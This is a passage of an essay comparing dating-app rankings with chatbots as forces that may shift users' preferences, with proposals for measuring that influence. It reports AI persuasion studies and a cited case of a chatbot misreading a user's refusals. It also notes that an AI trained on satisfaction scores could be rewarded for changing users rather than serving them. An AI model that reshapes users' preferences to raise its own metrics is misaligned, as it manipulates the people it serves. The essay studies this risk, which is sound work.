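A dating platform's ranking algorithm learns from narrow signals such as likes, which don't show why a woman who used to choose lawyers now chooses teachers. A chatbot could ask her, and in principle it can also find out which changes in her preferences she would welcome, so poor information is less of an excuse than it is for a dating algorithm.

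But software can misread rich information too. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) illustrates this with an imagined user who keeps refusing to write a work report. The chatbot treats the refusals and the continued conversation as evidence that the user would prefer to finish the report before resting. A dating app makes a similar mistake if it takes another hour of swiping as proof that the user is enjoying it.

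Dating apps and chatbots also learn from different people. A dating app retrains on data from its own users, while the raters who shape a chatbot are often not its users. If a conversation changes a user's mind, that change may never reach the chatbot's training data, so the feedback loop is weaker than in a dating app, although memory and personalisation strengthen it.

The largest difference between dating rankings and chatbots is that a ranking can only choose among profiles that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own arguments and can adapt them to the reader. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another study they cite, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. That change was probably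 for the better. These studies measured opinions and beliefs, not what people want from life, but they are better evidence of lasting influence than anything researchers have found for dating rankings.

Intent makes little difference in either case. Nobody has shown that a dating company set out to change its users' tastes, or that its software changed them. But the learner in Krueger and colleagues' game was a single adjustable number, which can't intend anything, and selection still produced the behaviour they were testing for. A dating company's software might therefore change its users even if the company means well, though a financial incentive to change them doesn't prove that it has.

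A dating app records only users' choices among the options it gave them, and a chatbot's developer has the same problem when raters choose between two answers but would have preferred a third. This is the safest lesson to carry over from dating apps to AI, and it holds even if the apps don't change what people want.

### What companies should measure

Companies should record what they showed people as well as what people chose. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method needs both, as does any attempt to correct likes for exposure. For a dating app, the record would include the order of the profiles, the filters and any badges. For a chatbot, it would include the model version, any stored information about the user, and the answer given. Because a chatbot usually shows one answer at a time, the developer would need to occasionally offer randomly chosen alternatives to learn what else the user might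 have preferred.

Companies should also keep randomly chosen comparison groups to measure how much their systems change users' preferences. Suppose 70% of a dating app's new users prefer type X. Five months later, 50% of users with the normal ranking prefer it, compared with 62% of those with a random ranking. The normal ranking then accounts for about 12 points of the 20-point fall, and the other 8 would have happened anyway. A chatbot company could similarly give some users a version without memory, or one that it does not retrain.

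This comparison would miss influence that spreads from person to person. If AI changes how a whole society thinks about relationships, people in the comparison group will hear the new ideas from their friends, and both groups' views will change together. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking society as a whole, for example by measuring how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are.

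Companies should also survey preferences separately from behaviour, though Kanwal and Tran caution that asking about preferences can affect them. For instance, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Asking both groups the same questions at the same times would deal with much of this problem.

The survey answers should also not be used to train the software. If the app in the example were trained to raise the woman's satisfaction score, changing her so that she scores 12 with Y instead of 10 with X would count as an improvement. An outside research team could hold the answers and report only the differences between groups.

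Finally, companies need to follow up with people who leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 chatbot users stay and 90% of them are satisfied, while only 30% of the 400 who left were. A company surveying only current users would report 90% satisfaction, but the figure for all 1,000 is 66%. On a dating app the error could go the other way, because some of those who left are living with someone they met there. A short survey of a random sample of former users, a few months after they leave, would show the company whether its figure is too high or too low.
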